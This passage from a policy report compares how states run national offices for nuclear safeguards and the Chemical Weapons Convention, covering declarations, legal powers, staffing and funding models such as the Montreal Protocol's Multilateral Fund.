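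The IAEA then states how much material is unaccounted for in each area, with the limits of accuracy. It can't do this if inspectors have no access, however good a state's accounts are. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a resolution on Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. According to the resolution (IAEA, 2026), inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, far longer than normal practice allows. Nobody outside Iran can confirm that its declarations describe the present stock.

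Accounts also cover only what a state has declared. A secret enrichment plant has no material balance area, so there is no gap in its accounts to investigate. The IAEA looks for undeclared activity mainly under the additional protocol, a separate agreement that gives it more information and wider access. According to Sada El-Balad, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had an additional protocol in force in 2025. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

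### States with very little nuclear material

Most members of the NPT have no nuclear plants, and the full cycle of accounts and declarations would make little sense for a country whose only nuclear material is a few blocks of depleted uranium in a hospital. Since 1971 the IAEA has therefore offered such states a lighter arrangement, the small quantities protocol. The IAEA's 2011 overview for states with limited nuclear material lists about 100 states with one, so safeguards usually take this lighter form in much of the world.

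Most of the detailed procedures remain suspended as long as the state keeps no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and stays below certain limits. It can have up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, for example, and up to one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the equivalent is its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. At 4%, a common level for power reactor fuel, 125 kg of uranium counts as one kilogram (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1).

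The state must still have an SSAC, though in practice this may be one official with a register. The official must find out which hospitals, universities and drilling companies use nuclear material, and fill in a form with the location, owner, type and weight of each item. The official records plutonium and enriched uranium to the nearest gram, and natural or depleted uranium to the nearest kilogram. Later imports and exports can go into a single annual report. A state with no nuclear material need only send a short note saying so.

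Under the original small quantities protocol, the IAEA had no right to an initial report and no practical way to inspect, so it had to accept a state's request for the protocol as evidence that the state had almost no nuclear material. On 20 September 2005 the Board of Governors changed the standard text. States with the revised protocol must send an initial report, tell the IAEA once they decide to build a nuclear facility, and allow inspections. The Board also closed the protocol to states with existing or planned nuclear facilities and asked the IAEA's staff to help the remaining states develop their state systems of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSACs).

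The early warning about new facilities matters because a country can stop qualifying for the protocol. The United Arab Emirates was on the 2011 list and now has a nuclear power station. An official who has only recorded hospital shielding can't take over a reactor's accounts at short notice.

A government only has to send a letter to accept the revised text, and the change takes effect on the day the IAEA receives it. The IAEA wrote to the states concerned in December 2005 and provided a model reply, but some states still had not answered twenty years later. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols during 2025, according to Sada El-Balad, which left 11 states on the original text. Because replying takes little effort, neglect probably explains many of the delays, although the reply also commits a government to reporting and inspections that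 it might prefer to avoid.

The IAEA now draws no safeguards conclusion for these 11 states because the restrictions in the original text leave it no credible basis for one. It reached conclusions for the other 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2025. Withholding a conclusion is a mild sanction, but other governments notice it. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, urges the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.

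The number of states with no agreement at all is also falling. Comprehensive agreements with Guinea and Somalia came into force in 2026, according to the same statement. An IAEA report to its General Conference shows that Timor-Leste's agreement was in force by mid-2025, together with a protocol based on the revised text. Of the NPT members that had no agreement at the end of 2024, only Equatorial Guinea still appears to lack one.

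These figures show which states have out-of-date agreements, but they are a poor guide to which states have a working office, since a government can sign the revised text and still have nobody who knows where its depleted uranium is. The IAEA may well know which systems are weak, but paragraph 5 of the model agreement prevents it from publishing what it learns through safeguards. It can publish even a summary of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for the release of the year's safeguards statement and the background to it, which suggests that member governments do not assume even this much will be published.

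The IAEA's training work is indirect evidence that many national systems need help. Its COMPASS programme, which aims to strengthen national safeguards authorities, had finished its first regular cycle by November 2026. The agency also sends advisory missions to states that ask for them.

### Chemical plants and their yearly reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses national accounts, but simpler ones. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, along with closely related substances, all with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene.

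A plant must report if it handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals, much less for a few of the most toxic, and 30 tonnes produced for Schedule 3 chemicals. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals generally have to report as well, because some could be converted to weapons production. These "other chemical production facilities" include many ordinary factories.

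Companies report to the National Authority, which combines their figures into the state's declaration and sends it to the OPCW in The Hague. The state also declares aggregate national data, which are its totals for each Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, including imports and exports. A country with no chemical plants may still have to report these totals if its companies import scheduled chemicals.

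Declarations are due at three points in the year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the latest record:

| Declaration | Deadline | States that declared activities | Of these, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past activities in 2024, all types of site and national totals | 31 March 2025 | 90 | 21 |
| Planned production at Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 24 | 3 |
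| Expected activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites in 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 37 | 2 |

Nearly a quarter of the states with something to declare for 2024 were late. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states with declarable activities had reported on 2025, compared with 69 a year earlier. If about 90 states again had something to declare, roughly a quarter missed the deadline.

The delays varied widely, which a single rate does not show. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia reported on 1 April 2025, one day late, and Ireland and Singapore followed within the week. Ten of the 21 had reported by the end of April. Turkmenistan reported in November, and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, one day before the next declaration was due. Kuwait also met that next deadline, so it may have submitted both declarations together.

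States with more chemical industry were not late more often. Of the 90 states, 14 had only national totals to report, and six of them were late, all reporting in May or later. Among the other 76, which had factories or laboratories to declare, 15 were late. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. An official in a country with large chemical companies can ask people whose job includes filling in the forms. For national totals, an official often needs trade figures from customs or from importers who may never have heard of the Convention.

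The OPCW can do little about lateness except publish it. In 2007 its Executive Council, a committee of member states, asked governments that expected difficulties to say so as early as possible. By the 2026 deadline only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had done so, and all three had been late the year before.

Missing declarations are also hard to interpret. Eleven states sent nil declarations for 2024, reporting that they had nothing to declare. Together with the 90, that makes 101 of the Convention's 193 members. Most of the other 92 presumably have nothing to declare, but without a nil declaration the OPCW can't tell a country with no relevant chemicals from one that hasn't checked. The IAEA partly avoids this problem because it generally expects a yearly or quarterly nil declaration from a state with no nuclear material.

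Chemical accounts are weaker evidence than nuclear ones, even when they arrive on time. A factory turns scheduled chemicals into other products, and the Convention doesn't require it to measure every batch or explain every missing kilogram, so its accounts have no equivalent of the 1.8 kg in the plutonium balance. An inspector at a declared site can check whether the figures are plausible and whether the plant is making anything prohibited. The looser standard is reasonable for most chemicals, because a company can use a tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical in an afternoon, and nuclear-style records would cost a lot and add little safety.

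### What makes such accounts possible

Nuclear accounting works well because uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track. They can be weighed, they do not disappear in ordinary chemical processing, and instruments can identify them by their radiation. The rules also leave out material that would be hard to track. The full procedures apply only once material is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich, so the IAEA does not have to check the accounts of every uranium mine. Scheduled chemicals can also be counted, but companies use them up all the time, so the Convention requires only yearly totals above a threshold. AI chips can be counted too, which is why some proposals for AI treaties begin with them.

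The national office must also find the sites that have something to declare. Reactors are easy, because the state has to describe them to the IAEA before any fuel arrives. A university laboratory with a few grams of uranium, or a small company that has just begun to import a Schedule 3 chemical, is harder. An official may have to search customs records or hospital purchases for sites whose owners do not know that they have anything to report, and international inspectors are unlikely to find these sites first.

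The national office also needs operators to be legally required to answer its requests. According to the IAEA's 2011 overview, an effective SSAC needs legislation and regulations as well as trained staff, and the IAEA helps states draft laws that let the national office collect the information. Without such a law, a state-owned laboratory may still answer because a minister tells it to, but a private drilling company with depleted uranium in its equipment can legally ignore the request.

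## Legal form and powers over companies and sites

A drilling company would have to answer an official's request if a law backed it. A government can usually create the national office by decree, an order that a president, prime minister or cabinet issues without a vote in parliament. The OPCW's 2008 model decree is a template for such an order, but several of its clauses work only if parliament has also passed an implementing law.

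### A board and a secretariat

The model decree divides the National Authority into a Secretariat and a Board, an inter-ministerial committee that takes the decisions. It suggests that the Board include eight ministries (foreign affairs, defence, environment, agriculture, health, justice, trade and industry), the police, customs, a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's trade association. The Board proposes laws and regulations, comments on those drafted by others, checks whether new international agreements are compatible with the Convention, and helps settle the country's positions at the OPCW. The government chooses whether the Board decides by simple majority or by consensus. Consensus prevents a ministry from being outvoted on its own sites, but it also allows any single member to hold up a bill.

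The Secretariat does the daily work under a coordinator whom the Board appoints. It writes to the OPCW and other National Authorities, submits the declarations, coordinates the ministries and keeps a register of activities involving the relevant chemicals. The Convention does not require a register, but National Authorities have found one useful for sending reminders, including to firms close to the reporting threshold. Article 15 of the decree obliges every relevant government body to support the Secretariat, whereas a point of contact for Resolution 1540 cannot count on such support.

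Four of the eleven functions in the decree's introductory note need little more than someone who can handle correspondence competently: answering the OPCW's questions, cooperating with other states parties, responding to OPCW requests for assistance, and cooperating in peaceful chemistry. The other seven involve companies, sites or their secrets. They include declarations, licences, inspections, enforcement, collecting data on chemicals, controlling imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, and protecting classified information.

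### How states have arranged the work

Governments can choose the form of their national authority, and their choices vary widely. A centralised authority carries out every part of the Convention itself, while a decentralised one mainly passes messages between the OPCW in The Hague and the ministries that do the work. By 2008 most states had an inter-ministerial body, usually chaired by the foreign ministry and sometimes by the ministry of defence or industry. According to the OPCW, states with a large chemical industry or weapons to destroy may prefer a standalone agency.

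China has a large industry and several layers of administration. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes a joint meeting of ministries that settles the main issues, an office in the industry ministry that runs daily business, and provincial agencies. Some areas with a lot of chemical industry also have city and county agencies. By March 2025 China had received 710 OPCW inspections.

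The notes to the model decree describe several smaller or less centralised arrangements as they stood in October 2008, and some may have changed since. France divided the work among five ministers. The foreign minister, as the National Authority, received inspection notices, signed agreements with the OPCW and sent in the declarations. The defence minister dealt with military sites, the interior minister with old chemical munitions, the industry minister with most civilian plants, and the customs minister with imports and exports. A committee advised the foreign minister.

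The French division lets each ministry use the officials and powers it already has, without requiring the defence ministry to hand control of its bases to another department. Its main drawback is delay. When the OPCW announced an inspection at a factory, the foreign minister acknowledged the notice and forwarded it to the other ministers concerned. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies facing inspection, the OPCW need give only 48 hours' notice before arriving at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, so one slow ministry could use up most of the preparation time. The foreign minister also depended on colleagues of equal rank for most of the declaration's contents.

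Portugal's foreign ministry was likewise the National Authority, but the Authority's secretariat was inside a scientific research institute. This gave the diplomats access to people who could judge whether a company's figures made chemical sense. However, a research institute has little experience of enforcement, so the case of a stubborn company would soon pass to the ministry or the police, which have less expertise in chemistry.

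Panama's secretariat was in the health ministry, with other authorities in support. This is probably cheap for a country with little chemical industry, and health officials are likely to know something about toxic substances. But such a country may have only its trade to declare, and customs has the trade figures. The OPCW suggests that governments consider a clause from Singapore's law on chemicals in transit, which would be useful to Panama because of its busy canal. The clause lets the authority demand details of scheduled chemicals on a ship, summon the ship's master, and withhold port clearance until the ship complies. A health ministry would need help from the port authority and the coast guard to use it.

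Belarus had no secretariat. A commission of experts from the agencies concerned was responsible for carrying out the Convention and resolving any problems, and the National Authority kept the other functions. This arrangement requires few new staff and makes specialists available when problems arise. But commission members have other jobs and may lack time for routine work, such as contacting companies that have forgotten to submit their declarations. Burkina Faso had a secretariat, but its members came from the same ministries as the board that supervised it, so those ministries were largely supervising themselves.

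The OPCW's notes describe these forms but don't compare their results, so their advantages and drawbacks have to be inferred. The French form probably suits a country whose ministries are strong and used to working together. In a country with only a few declarable sites, it would involve five ministers in work that one official could do.

### Why a decree cannot bind a company

A decree binds government employees because they must obey their superiors. A president can therefore order the customs service to share its figures with the Secretariat. In most constitutional systems, however, only parliament, or a minister using a power that parliament has granted, can oblige private people such as factory owners to hand over records, let inspectors onto their premises or pay a fine.

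The model decree assumes that such a law exists. Its preamble cites two laws, with blanks for their numbers, one approving ratification of the Convention and the other implementing it. The clauses on licences, confidentiality and suspected violations all refer to the second law. The clause on information does not refer to it, and although it empowers the Secretariat to require any person or company to provide information relevant to the Convention, it sets no procedure or penalty. If a government issued the decree without passing the law, its officials would have a very broad right to ask questions but no lawful way to deal with a refusal.

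The OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, also treats setting up the National Authority separately from imposing duties. Under the checklist, legislation "shall require mandatory reporting" by people and companies and must contain provisions on access to facilities. It "may" set up the National Authority, since some states do this by regulation instead.

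In practice this tends to produce three layers of rules. An act creates the duties and offences, regulations set the thresholds, forms and deadlines, and a decree or administrative decision names the office. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains illustrative clauses, some of which only authorise later regulations, since some legal systems may not accept regulations without that basis. The opening words of the United Kingdom's *Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996* state that the minister makes them "in exercise of the powers conferred on him by section 23(1)" of the act that parliament had passed six months earlier. Without that subsection, the regulations would not have been binding.

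A parliament can also put most of this into one statute. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) covers the Convention office, a controller who deals with permits and notifications, and national inspectors with identity cards. Uganda's *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition and Control Act, 2016*, published by Laws.Africa, provides for naming the National Authority and for licences, searches and inspections.

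The rule has exceptions because constitutions differ. China's government has controlled chemicals since 1995 mainly through regulations it issues itself, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the legislature's standing committee added the illegal manufacture and use of poisonous substances to the criminal law in 2001. In some other countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law, but this does not solve the problem, because the Convention places obligations on states and does not set a fine for a company that hides its records.

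### Six powers, and what fails without them

The decree gives the Secretariat six powers that directly affect companies and sites. Four are in the main text, and the other two, licensing and sending national inspectors, are in brackets.

The first power is to demand information from any person or company. Most of the other powers depend on it, because an authority cannot license or inspect a company it doesn't know about. The OPCW's sample clauses let the authority demand relevant information, by notice, from anyone it has reason to believe holds it. They also require companies to keep records and to report the loss or theft of scheduled chemicals without delay. Without these duties, a declaration contains only what companies volunteer, and the state may unknowingly submit a false one.

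Licensing, the first bracketed power, lets a state refuse an activity before it starts. The Convention limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. A state that relied only on yearly reports might not learn that it had passed the limit until it added up the figures. Some form of advance control is therefore necessary, and the OPCW's checklist calls for licences for plants that produce these chemicals. The brackets mean only that the National Authority need not issue the licences itself. Some states leave this to a ministry that already runs a licensing or export-control system and consults the National Authority about applications. The OPCW also suggests that states could exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

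A state that also leaves out national inspectors has to rely on what companies tell it. The first outsider to compare a factory's records with its declaration may then be an OPCW inspector, whose report goes to The Hague. Most states have national inspections, according to the OPCW. These can be gentler than international ones, because if a company appeals to a court, the office can usually wait for the ruling and return later. The decree is slightly inconsistent on this point, because a later article, which is not in brackets, requires the Secretariat to assign inspectors that the government may have chosen not to appoint.

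Escorting international inspectors has a legal purpose. The head of the escort team represents the state to both the inspectors and the company. Escorts make sure the inspectors stay within the Convention's rules and the company does what the law requires. Without them, the company would have to argue with the inspectors alone, and the state would have nobody present when a dispute began. Under the sample clauses, the office may assume a company consents to an inspection unless the company objects. If it objects, the National Authority applies for a search warrant, and an appeal against the warrant does not delay the inspection. Some inspections last at most 24 hours, so even a one-day delay could defeat them.

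Officials also need rules on confidential data, and the Convention requires every state to protect the information it receives under the treaty. Declarations can show how much a factory makes and what it uses to make it. A company that expects its figures to reach competitors has a reason to delay its report or leave something out. The OPCW's sample clause lets companies mark their own information as confidential. It permits disclosure without their consent only to implement the Convention, to enforce the act or to deal with a public safety emergency.

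The last power, to refer offences for prosecution, is the weakest in the decree. The Secretariat must cooperate with the enforcement authorities when it suspects a violation of the implementing law, so it depends on that law to define the offences. The sample clauses include offences for obstructing inspectors and ignoring the licensing or declaration rules. Where no such offences exist, a company that ignores a notice is likely to receive only another notice.

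### The United Kingdom's National Authority

The British system has neither the Board nor the Secretariat of the model decree. None of the 39 sections of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* sets up a National Authority. The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any minister with that title, and civil servants use them on the minister's behalf. The government can therefore move the National Authority to another department without amending the Act. It is now in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which was created in 2023.

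The Act, as parliament passed it, covers the six powers as follows:

| Power | Model decree | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Main text | Sections 21–23: a fine for ignoring a notice; up to two years in prison for a knowingly false answer |
| License | Bracketed | Sections 19–20: a fine for making, holding or using Schedule 1 chemicals without a licence |
| Send national inspectors | Bracketed | No power of routine inspection; section 29 allows a search under warrant if there are grounds to suspect an offence |
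| Escort international inspectors | Main text | Sections 25–26: a fine for obstructing the inspectors or their escorts |
| Protect confidential data | Main text | Section 32: up to two years in prison for unlawful disclosure |
| Refer offences | Main text | Section 31: most prosecutions need the consent of the Secretary of State, and those for making or using weapons need the Attorney General's (with different rules in Scotland) |

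The minister can use the information powers to find companies as well as question them. Section 23 lets the minister make regulations that oblige people of a given description to come forward, as the 1996 regulations did. The minister can then use section 22 to demand information from them in a set form and by a set date, and to make them keep records in case the office has questions later. Section 21 allows more pointed questions if the minister suspects an offence. The duty to come forward saves officials some of the work of finding unknown importers, but it works only if companies know about the regulations.

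According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 it received past-activity declarations from one organisation with Schedule 1 chemicals, nine with Schedule 2 chemicals, none with Schedule 3 chemicals, and 66 that made other organic chemicals in large amounts. Another 253 declarations contributed only to the national totals. There are so many of these because the UK sets no minimum quantity for them, so even small users and traders of Schedule 2 chemicals, and small producers and traders of Schedule 3 chemicals, have to report. Declared industry has shrunk a good deal since 1997, when 11 organisations declared Schedule 3 chemicals and 132 declared other organic chemicals. The number reporting for the national totals has fallen much less,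 from 281 in 2004, so an office like this one can keep most of its paperwork even when the number of large factories it deals with halves.

The office sent the OPCW its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, which nearly a quarter of the states with something to declare missed. It submitted both declarations about 2026 more than five weeks early. Its legal powers probably help, since it can set deadlines for companies and fine those that ignore them. It also has an online database for declarations and nearly three decades of practice, so the Act does not fully explain its punctuality.

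The OPCW carried out five inspections in the UK in 2025, three at producers of other organic chemicals and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. When the OPCW notifies the UK National Authority of an inspection, the Authority immediately telephones the company. Its escort team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory, meets the inspectors at the airport, checks their passports, mandate and equipment, and takes them to the site within 12 hours of their arrival. The company gives a briefing, and the inspectors then tour the plant and go through the records.

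At plants that handle scheduled chemicals, inspectors compare what the site bought and made with what it used, sold or threw away. The company must therefore be able to produce invoices and stock records. The escorts can help the company protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or letting the inspectors pick files at random from a cabinet. Before the inspection team leaves, the escorts check that it has erased its computer drives and is not taking documents without the company's consent.

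If the records are inadequate or the inspectors can't see enough of the site, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty", a rare finding that suggests to every other member that the country may be breaking the Convention. The company can face prosecution. The Act also makes it hard to stop an inspection in progress. Once the minister has authorised it, no court may question the authorisation until the inspection is over, and police officers helping the escorts may use reasonable force.

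The three inspections at producers of other organic chemicals compare with 66 organisations that declared them. At that rate, an average producer would be inspected by the OPCW about once in 22 years, although there were twice as many such inspections in 2024. The National Authority visits newly declared sites that handle large amounts of Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals, but mainly to explain the rules. For other sites, it relies on notices, and on a magistrate's warrant if it suspects a crime. The UK has left out a power here, as the decree allows, and the gap would matter more in a country whose companies were less used to regulation.

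Licensing is small by comparison. In 2025 the government issued licences for Schedule 1 chemicals to 11 organisations, two of which could also produce them. Imports and exports need separate licences under other laws, and a unit in the trade department handles exports, so the work is divided even though one office does most of it.

The annual report is the government's own account, so its statement that the OPCW praised "first-class co-operation" at every inspected site is not independent evidence. It gives no figures for prosecutions or for notices that companies ignored. The British record is good evidence that an office with these powers can run smoothly, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a company resists.

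### India's stronger authority

India gives more power to the office itself. *Section 7 in The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, in Indian Kanoon's online text, gives the National Authority by name the general duty to fulfil the Convention. The office can issue directions, and its enforcement officers can enter any building to check whether a declaration is correct, according to the sections of the Act published by India's National Authority for Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC). Enforcement officers also escort the OPCW's teams, according to NACWC's training manual, *Chemical Industry Inspections*. The office is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, and a steering committee under the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, oversees it, according to the Parliament of India. The committee is similar to the decree's board, but it ranks much higher than most boards will.

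British companies have more protection from their own government than Indian companies do, because British officials need a warrant to search a site that refuses them entry. Indian officials can check a doubtful declaration without first persuading a magistrate that someone may have committed a crime. Which system is better depends mostly on how far the government trusts its companies and how far the companies can trust its officials.

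India had a National Authority, as Article VII(4) requires, for eight years before the Act that now lets the authority's officers enter a factory took effect. The government first set up the authority by resolution on 5 May 1997, according to NACWC, six days after the Convention entered into force. Almost all of the Act took effect on 1 July 2005, according to the India Code, the government's database of legislation.

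## Staff and money

India's enforcement officers can enter any building to check a declaration, but the government has to employ enough of them to make the visits. Notices, licences and escort teams also take staff time. Most treaties let each government decide how much of this work to fund, and neither Article VII(4) of the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the IAEA's model agreement sets a minimum.

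For nuclear material, at least, the national authority's tasks are clear. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists three: to regulate all nuclear activities in the country, to give the IAEA correct and complete information on time, and to help its inspectors check that information. The authority should check the operators' figures for errors and omissions before sending them on, so the job involves more than forwarding reports.

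### Five safeguards offices

An IAEA guide to setting up a national safeguards authority includes a survey of five unnamed states, with staff numbers and workload for each. The staff numbers cover people who do safeguards work, but not managers or general administrative support. Multiplying these numbers by the share of time the staff spent on safeguards gives full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year.

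| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities or their accounting areas | 4 | 8 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Lines in accounting reports, per year | 2,970 | 29,205 | 238 | None given | 140 |
| IAEA visits, per year | 9 | 68 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| National inspections, per year | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff doing safeguards work | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of their time on safeguards | 50% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
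| Safeguards work in FTE | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The totals for lines and visits include several approximate entries, and some of the visits may have taken place on the same trip. Even so, the offices are clearly small, with about 7.5 full-time equivalents working on safeguards across all five and three at the largest.

State 2 reported about 200 times as many lines as State 5 with seven to eight times the staff time. Software probably explains most of the difference, because a database can check 20,000 batches almost as easily as 100. States 1, 2 and 3 had dedicated databases, State 4 was still developing its tools, and State 5 used a basic spreadsheet.

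Inspections are harder to automate. State 2 had up to 68 IAEA visits a year, most of them random or interim inspections, and carried out 15 inspections of its own. Three colleagues from outside its five-person core team took part in about 30% of the inspections.

The size of an office doesn't closely follow the amount of nuclear material in the state. State 4 had only small users and no nuclear facility, but its office had four people and spent more time on safeguards than the office in State 5, which had two facilities. Staff members' other duties may matter as much as the material. The four people in State 4 also worked on nuclear security and sat on committees. The two in State 5 were mainly safety analysts who each spent about one day a week on safeguards. A day a week is still more than most of the Resolution 1540 contacts in Gahlaut's survey spent on their role.

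One day a week was probably enough to file State 5's 140 lines. But it made no national inspections, and neither of its two officials had the authority to make one, so nobody from the government compared the operators' records with the material. State 4 made no national inspections either, although all four of its staff had the authority.

Nobody outside the IAEA can check these figures because the states are unnamed, and some of the answers are imprecise. State 3, for example, counted four science graduates among three staff. Five countries are also too few to support a rule about how many staff a given number of sites requires. The figures do suggest that a country with one or two small facilities can manage its nuclear accounts with less than two full-time equivalents, if other officials can step in.

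The survey results do not include salaries or budgets. According to the guide, most safeguards authorities get their money from the government's general budget, and some also charge their licensees. One authority receives a fixed sum from the state each year for technical support, emergency planning and international obligations, and collects fees for the rest. Fees work well where the licensees include power companies, but they would raise very little in a country like State 4, where 24 licensees held only material that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards.

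Equipment adds to the cost. The IAEA thinks any state would benefit from a small laboratory with handheld radiation monitors, scales and possibly a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their radiation. It warns governments to allow for maintenance before deciding how much to buy. Sharing the laboratory with radiation safety officials or a university reduces the cost. For an authority with insecure funding, the guide suggests a written assessment of the activities that would go unlicensed or unchecked if the money ran short. This would give the finance ministry specific consequences to consider.

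### Signs of thin staffing

There is no similar comparison for National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the 193 members, all except Somalia, had one at the end of July 2025, but it does not give staff numbers. One or two officials can be enough for a country with little chemical industry, so a small staff would not by itself show that an authority is understaffed.

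The best evidence that these offices are short of staff and money is the work they fail to do. In March 2025 the OPCW asked every member for an update on its laws, and 136 replied. Only nine of the 27 states without implementing legislation answered (33%), compared with 127 of the other 166 (77%). A few governments told the OPCW that limited staff, turnover, poor record-keeping and a lack of technical expertise made it hard even to assess their own position.

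Lack of staff is only one possible reason for the silence, since a government that doesn't care about the Convention will not answer either. The OPCW gives several explanations for missing laws, including more pressing priorities, elections that bring in politicians who have never heard of the subject, and disagreement among ministries. An extra official in the National Authority could help with new politicians and perhaps with disagreement among ministries, but not much with competing priorities.

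Updating a law is a better test of whether anyone is at work than passing one, because even countries that already have a law must keep it up to date. In 2019 the members agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had put it into their law or had no need to, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW. Those 99 include all 27 states without legislation, so at least 72 states had a chemical weapons law that might contain an outdated list.

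A donor can send a lawyer to help draft an act, and the job ends when parliament passes it. Noticing that a schedule has changed and getting a minister to sign the amendment is routine work for whoever is in the office that year. Some small states seem to have nobody doing it. Kiribati and Niue have legislation that covers all the OPCW's initial measures, but the latest information on both in the OPCW's table dates from 2010. For the Comoros it dates from 2011, and for Lesotho from 2012. These states' laws may still be good, but the OPCW can't easily tell.

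### A promise to try

The Rotterdam Convention is unusual among these treaties because it mentions resources, but Article 4 only obliges a government to "seek to ensure" that its national authorities have enough. The EU AI Act requires governments to provide adequate money and people. Rotterdam's drafters presumably chose weaker wording because many of the countries that most needed the treaty could not have guaranteed adequate resources.

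The treaty does give the office regular work, however, and neglecting it has consequences. For each of the more than fifty chemicals on the Convention's list, a party must tell the secretariat whether it will accept imports. It can consent, refuse or consent on conditions, and must reply within nine months of receiving the guidance document on the chemical. An office that can't evaluate a pesticide in that time may send an interim answer, and may ask for more information or for help with the evaluation.

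If an importing country does not answer, the other parties must stop their exporters from shipping the chemical there for one year, unless the country has already registered it, has used it before without restricting it, or gives explicit consent. After that year, exporting governments no longer have to block shipments under the treaty. The secretariat reports missing answers to all the parties every six months, so exporters can find out which countries have not replied.

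This arrangement protects an understaffed ministry for a year and then leaves it exposed. The time limit is a reasonable compromise, since a permanent ban would let a government block imports by neglect and could deprive farmers of products they legally use. But the countries most likely to miss the deadline are also those whose customs officers are least likely to stop a shipment at the port.

### A treaty that pays for the office

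The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helps pay for the national office. Its Multilateral Fund has helped developing countries comply since 1990, according to MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations. Industrialised members refill the Fund every three years. Most of its money goes to projects such as converting factories to safer chemicals, but it also makes "institutional strengthening" grants, which support the national ozone unit, the small government office that handles the Protocol.

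An ozone unit collects the figures on chemicals that the country must report every year, helps run the import licensing system, and prepares the plans on which further project money depends. A country that can't produce its figures puts the larger grants at risk, so its government has a financial reason to keep the unit working. The OPCW and the IAEA can offer a ministry little financial reward for sending its declarations on time.

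The Fund serves only developing countries, so the Global Environment Facility (GEF), another international fund, has paid for similar work in some former Soviet states. A review by GEF IEO (2011), the facility's evaluation office, gives the budget of one such project, for Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan:

| Source of money | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GEF grant | 835,000 | 67% |
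| The agencies running the project | 300,000 | 24% |
| The four governments | 108,040 | 9% |
| Total | 1,243,040 | 100% |

The total comes to about $311,000 per country over the life of the project, of which each government contributed $27,000 on average. At that rate, supporting a hundred countries would cost about $31 million per round. The project's title describes its work as "continued" institutional strengthening, so this was not the first round of help.

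The small government share is the main worry about this model. If outsiders pay nine-tenths of the cost of an office, the finance ministry has little reason to include it in the national budget, and the office may close when the grants stop. UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) told the Fund to consider whether money for institutional strengthening would remain available, especially for countries that use only small amounts of the controlled chemicals. Such a country may finish its phase-out early and run out of projects, but it still has to control imports and report to the Protocol's secretariat every year.

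Since then, the Kigali Amendment has added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, to the Protocol. This has given the ozone units new work and the Fund a reason to keep paying for them, so it is still unclear what will happen to the units when that funding ends.

The same evaluation suggested that other environmental agreements might take the Fund as a model. The case is fairly strong. The Montreal Protocol has universal membership, and MOPAN cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its pre-1980 condition by about the middle of the century if countries carry out all the treaty's provisions. The ozone units are only part of the reason for this success, since industry also found substitutes for most of the chemicals. A weapons treaty would have less to offer, because it has few factories to convert and its benefits are harder to express as a project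 with a budget.

### Mentors and tailored help

The OPCW supports National Authorities mostly with training and advice. In 2024 it ran 97 capacity-building activities for 2,765 experts (OPCW 2025). That is about 14 people for each member state, which is generous for a treaty whose smallest authorities may have one or two officials. But attendance figures measure effort, not whether the trained people were still in the job a year later.

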